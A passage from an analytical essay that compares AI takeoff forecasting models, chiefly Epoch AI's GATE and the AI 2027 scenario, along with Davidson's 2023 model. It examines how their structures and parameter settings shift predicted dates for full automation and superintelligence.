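| Rises to 25, then stops | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 5 | 2032 |
| Rises to 250, then stops | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2028 |
| Rises to 2,000 (the forecast) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2028 |

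If AI research stayed as fast as a superhuman coder makes it, OpenBrain would need 24 years to reach ASI. Automating the rest of the research cuts this to five years, even if AI never becomes a better researcher than the best human. Superhuman research skill cuts about four more years. The research speed multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are the hardest to defend, but a forecaster who rejected both would still expect ASI by about 2032.

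The first row also shows that AI's help matters most after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Without any help, OpenBrain would still build a SAR in March 2031, about when GATE reaches human-level AI for cognitive work if a third of all tasks are physical and those are the hardest to automate. The other 114 years of research come after that level, and GATE has no counterpart to them.

The same calculation can use GATE's research law in place of AI's help. If the planner spent all of its $25 trillion AI budget for 2025 on software research, software would improve about 3.3 times as fast as it does on the starting budget of $5 billion. With that multiplier, OpenBrain's 118 years of research would take 36 years. Spending all of world output each year would shorten this only to 29 years.

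Adding GATE's growing compute to AI 2027 would make a large difference only if AI did little to speed up progress. If training compute kept supplying about half of all progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland think it has recently, progress without AI's help would be about twice as fast, and the 118 years would become 59, although compute could not grow that fast for 59 years. With a multiplier of 25, the same compute growth would speed up progress by only about 4%.

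### Speeding GATE up

Changing T has the largest effect on GATE's date for full automation. If effective compute keeps growing about 8.5-fold a year, lowering T to 10^33 brings the date forward by almost four years, from 2034 to about 2030.

Under the same assumption about physical tasks, AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks more than a year and a half earlier, in 2028. GATE would then reach human-level AI for cognitive work within about a year of AI 2027's median date for the SAR, July 2027. Changing one number and narrowing the definition of the end point can therefore remove most of the gap in dates. However, a T that low also implies that AI could do nearly half of the world's tasks by the end of 2026, which is implausible.

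Cheaper chip expansion has a smaller effect. Epoch AI allows an adjustment exponent as low as 3 and a timescale as short as one year, compared with defaults of 4 and two years. At those settings, a planner who spent $25 trillion a year on chips for three years would end up with about seven times as much compute as at the defaults. On current trends, effective compute grows by slightly more than that in a year, so full automation would arrive less than a year earlier. Changing the FLOP gap would not alter the training run that full automation requires.

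Users cannot sensibly set everything to its fastest value at once. Besides lowering T, they can let extra running compute make up for a training run that is 10 million times too small, compared with 316 times by default. With both settings at their fastest values, AI could do every task after a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training run was five times as large, and Grok 4 cannot do every task.

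### Buying a software explosion

Returns to software research are harder to classify as structure or parameters because GATE's planner can get some of the effect of AI's contribution by spending more money. The table shows how long software would take to become 1,000 times as efficient under GATE's equation, with the starting budget and with 1,000 times that budget. The fast settings use the lowest φ that Epoch AI allows, 0.1, and the highest ceiling, 10^8. These times were again calculated by hand.

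| Settings | $5 billion a year | $5 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (λ = 0.14, φ = 0.32, ceiling 10^4) | 84 years | 32 years |
| Fast φ and ceiling, λ = 0.14 | 18 years | 7 years |
| Fast φ and ceiling, λ = 0.29 | 18 years | 2.5 years |

Changing the parameters alone can therefore cut the time from decades to a few years, provided the planner spends about 4.5% of world output on software research. This is 50 times what Dean expects the leading company to pay for all its compute in 2027. By contrast, OpenBrain gets its acceleration from AI researchers running on chips it already has.

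The last row sets λ, the exponent on research spending, to 0.29 because higher values don't fit both GATE's published ranges and the 70% a year that Epoch AI uses for the growth of today's software. Epoch AI lets users set λ as high as 1, but anyone who raises it also has to lower the constant in the research law, or software will grow much faster than 70% a year from the start. That constant is a separate setting with a minimum of 0.001, which it reaches when λ is about 0.29. With λ at 1, the constant would have to be about 10^−10. Most of GATE's range for λ, including the values that would represent very productive AI research, therefore conflicts with Epoch AI's growth rate for today's software.

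When GATE does produce a software explosion, economic output has to surge too. Potlogea and Ho mention annual growth of more than 1,000%, which would multiply world output more than elevenfold in a year. They therefore say GATE can't represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves rapidly without much change in economic growth.

GATE links software progress to economic output because better software increases all the world's effective compute, which the planner uses to automate the economy. Suppose software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in a year and the largest training run grows in proportion. At the default settings, AI can then do another 46% of all tasks. If it could already do half of them, the share rises to 96%, and output would increase about 65-fold with unlimited AI labour and no new capital. If it started at 30%, output would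 increase almost sixfold under the same assumptions. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can make the same software gain while the economy barely changes.

### What no setting can change

Besides the structural limits in the table, GATE fixes the order in which AI automates tasks. Epoch AI notes that economic incentives can change when GATE automates a task but not which task comes next. So a lab in GATE couldn't automate its own research first, even with a strong incentive to, whatever parameter values the user chose.

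GATE's program would also have trouble showing a takeoff as short as AI 2027's. Its default time step is one year, so the whole ten-month takeoff would fit inside a single step. It also divides the economy's tasks into just 20 groups when assigning digital workers. Users can choose a shorter time step, and Epoch AI says that other steps give similar results if they are short enough. But Epoch AI also warns that setting the FLOP gap below the recommended range can make automation too "jumpy" for the program to handle well, so the solver is least reliable for the abrupt scenarios that would most resemble AI 2027.

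### What the modellers and a reviewer say

Greenblatt's review is the most direct evidence from someone who tried to make GATE match a faster view. He found the 95th-percentile preset too slow and could not tell which parameters differed from earlier models. He tried other settings, but the simulation never finished for one of them. He tentatively concluded that he couldn't adjust the parameters to make up for his disagreements with the model, and he asked for presets closer to the views of people like him, if the model could produce them.

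According to the GATE paper, such presets combine extreme values of many parameters. The chance of all those values occurring together should be less than one in twenty, which makes the contrast with Greenblatt's median more striking. The calculations above support only part of his suspicion, since he could probably have moved full automation to an early date.

Kokotajlo and Lifland object to both GATE's structure and its parameters. On structure, they prefer Davidson's 2023 model, in which better software feeds directly into more research. They also consider GATE's software ceiling of 10^4 far too low and point out that Davidson's default is 10^12. GATE's ceiling can be set no higher than 10^8, so changing its settings could not fully resolve even this parameter objection.

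Kokotajlo and Lifland connect Epoch AI's structural choices with Erdil and Barnett's view that most of AI's value will come from broad automation. In their summary of that view, r, which must be above 1 for a software explosion, is probably near or below 1 once scarce compute and data are taken into account. Even if r started above 1, it would soon fall, and software efficiency would improve less than tenfold. If so, leaving AI researchers out of GATE matters little, because the feedback they create would soon fade. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to stay significantly above 1, which would make the omission serious. The dispute over structure is therefore partly a dispute over the value of r, which GATE's users cannot set directly.

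In the AI Futures Project's account of its revised model, Kokotajlo prioritizes questions about structure over evidence about parameters. The revised model assumes that compute for experiments is the bottleneck, and one question he wants to examine is whether research steps that must happen in sequence could limit progress. When he made these comments in December 2025, he expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year. METR's study at Anthropic has since provided some, but it can't show which equations will hold when no humans are involved.

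### Davidson's model as a bridge

Davidson's 2023 model, also called the Full Takeoff Model, falls between GATE and AI 2027. It bases its training requirement on comparisons with the brain, as GATE does, and its central estimate of 10^36 FLOP is close to GATE's 10^36.5. But it also divides AI research into tasks, which GATE does not, so AI speeds up research as it becomes able to do more of them. If Davidson's model and GATE had otherwise identical settings, the difference between their dates would show how much AI systems doing research contribute before full automation.

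Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than the model assumed, and with updated data it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. New inputs have therefore moved its date by roughly a decade with no change to the equations. GATE's median settings give 2034, so the remaining difference is only a few years.

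Even those few years can't all be due to AI researchers. Davidson's model covers only cognitive tasks, and in the earlier example leaving out physical work brought GATE's date forward by about two and a half years. Davidson's model also counts software progress since 2020 towards its requirement, which would make GATE's date a little over a year earlier. Its slightly lower requirement would bring the date forward by another half a year. Together these account for about four years, which could be the whole difference.

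The comparison is rough, but it agrees with the first row of the AI 2027 test. Having AI do research may change the date of human-level AI by only a few years and still make an enormous difference to what follows. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's 2023 analysis gave a 65% chance of a software explosion after full automation. If one happened, the median estimate was that effective compute would grow by a further two to three orders of magnitude. They note that his main model was not designed for the period after full automation, so the estimate comes from a separate part of his report.

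Published descriptions of GATE conflict on whether it splits AI research into tasks that AI can take over. Davidson's model does this, but in Epoch AI's paper, GATE's research input is total spending. Kokotajlo and Lifland described this difference correctly in April 2025 and identified it as the main change from Davidson's approach. A later description by AI Futures Project treats the two models together, as if both split research into tasks. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the models differ only in their parameters.

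### No published run separates the two

Neither the GATE paper nor the AI 2027 forecast includes a run that turns one model into the other one assumption at a time. The most useful experiment would add digital workers to GATE's research equation and leave everything else at its default. The change in GATE's dates would measure the effect of the research feedback before full automation. A second run would have to let AI improve beyond human level, which would require new equations for what that AI could do.

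The closest published example is AI Futures Project's comparison of its own two models of when a superhuman coder will arrive. At median settings, the date moved from January 2027 in the original model to December 2031 in the revised one. The forecasters attribute the five-year delay to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Updated parameter estimates | About 1 year |
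| Slower growth in the lab's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Adding compute for experiments as a research input | About 1 year |

The second and third changes are new numbers, the fourth is structural, and the first is mostly structural. The original model treated software progress as if it never got harder, which the forecasters hadn't realised. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. By this count, about three of the five years come from changes to the model's structure and two from changes to its inputs. AI Futures Project likewise says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

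This breakdown covers the period before the superhuman coder, so it can't be applied directly to takeoff. But it does show that changing a model's structure can move a team's forecast by years, even when the team's basic outlook stays the same. Updating the inputs can also make a large difference. Three months after publishing the revised model, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
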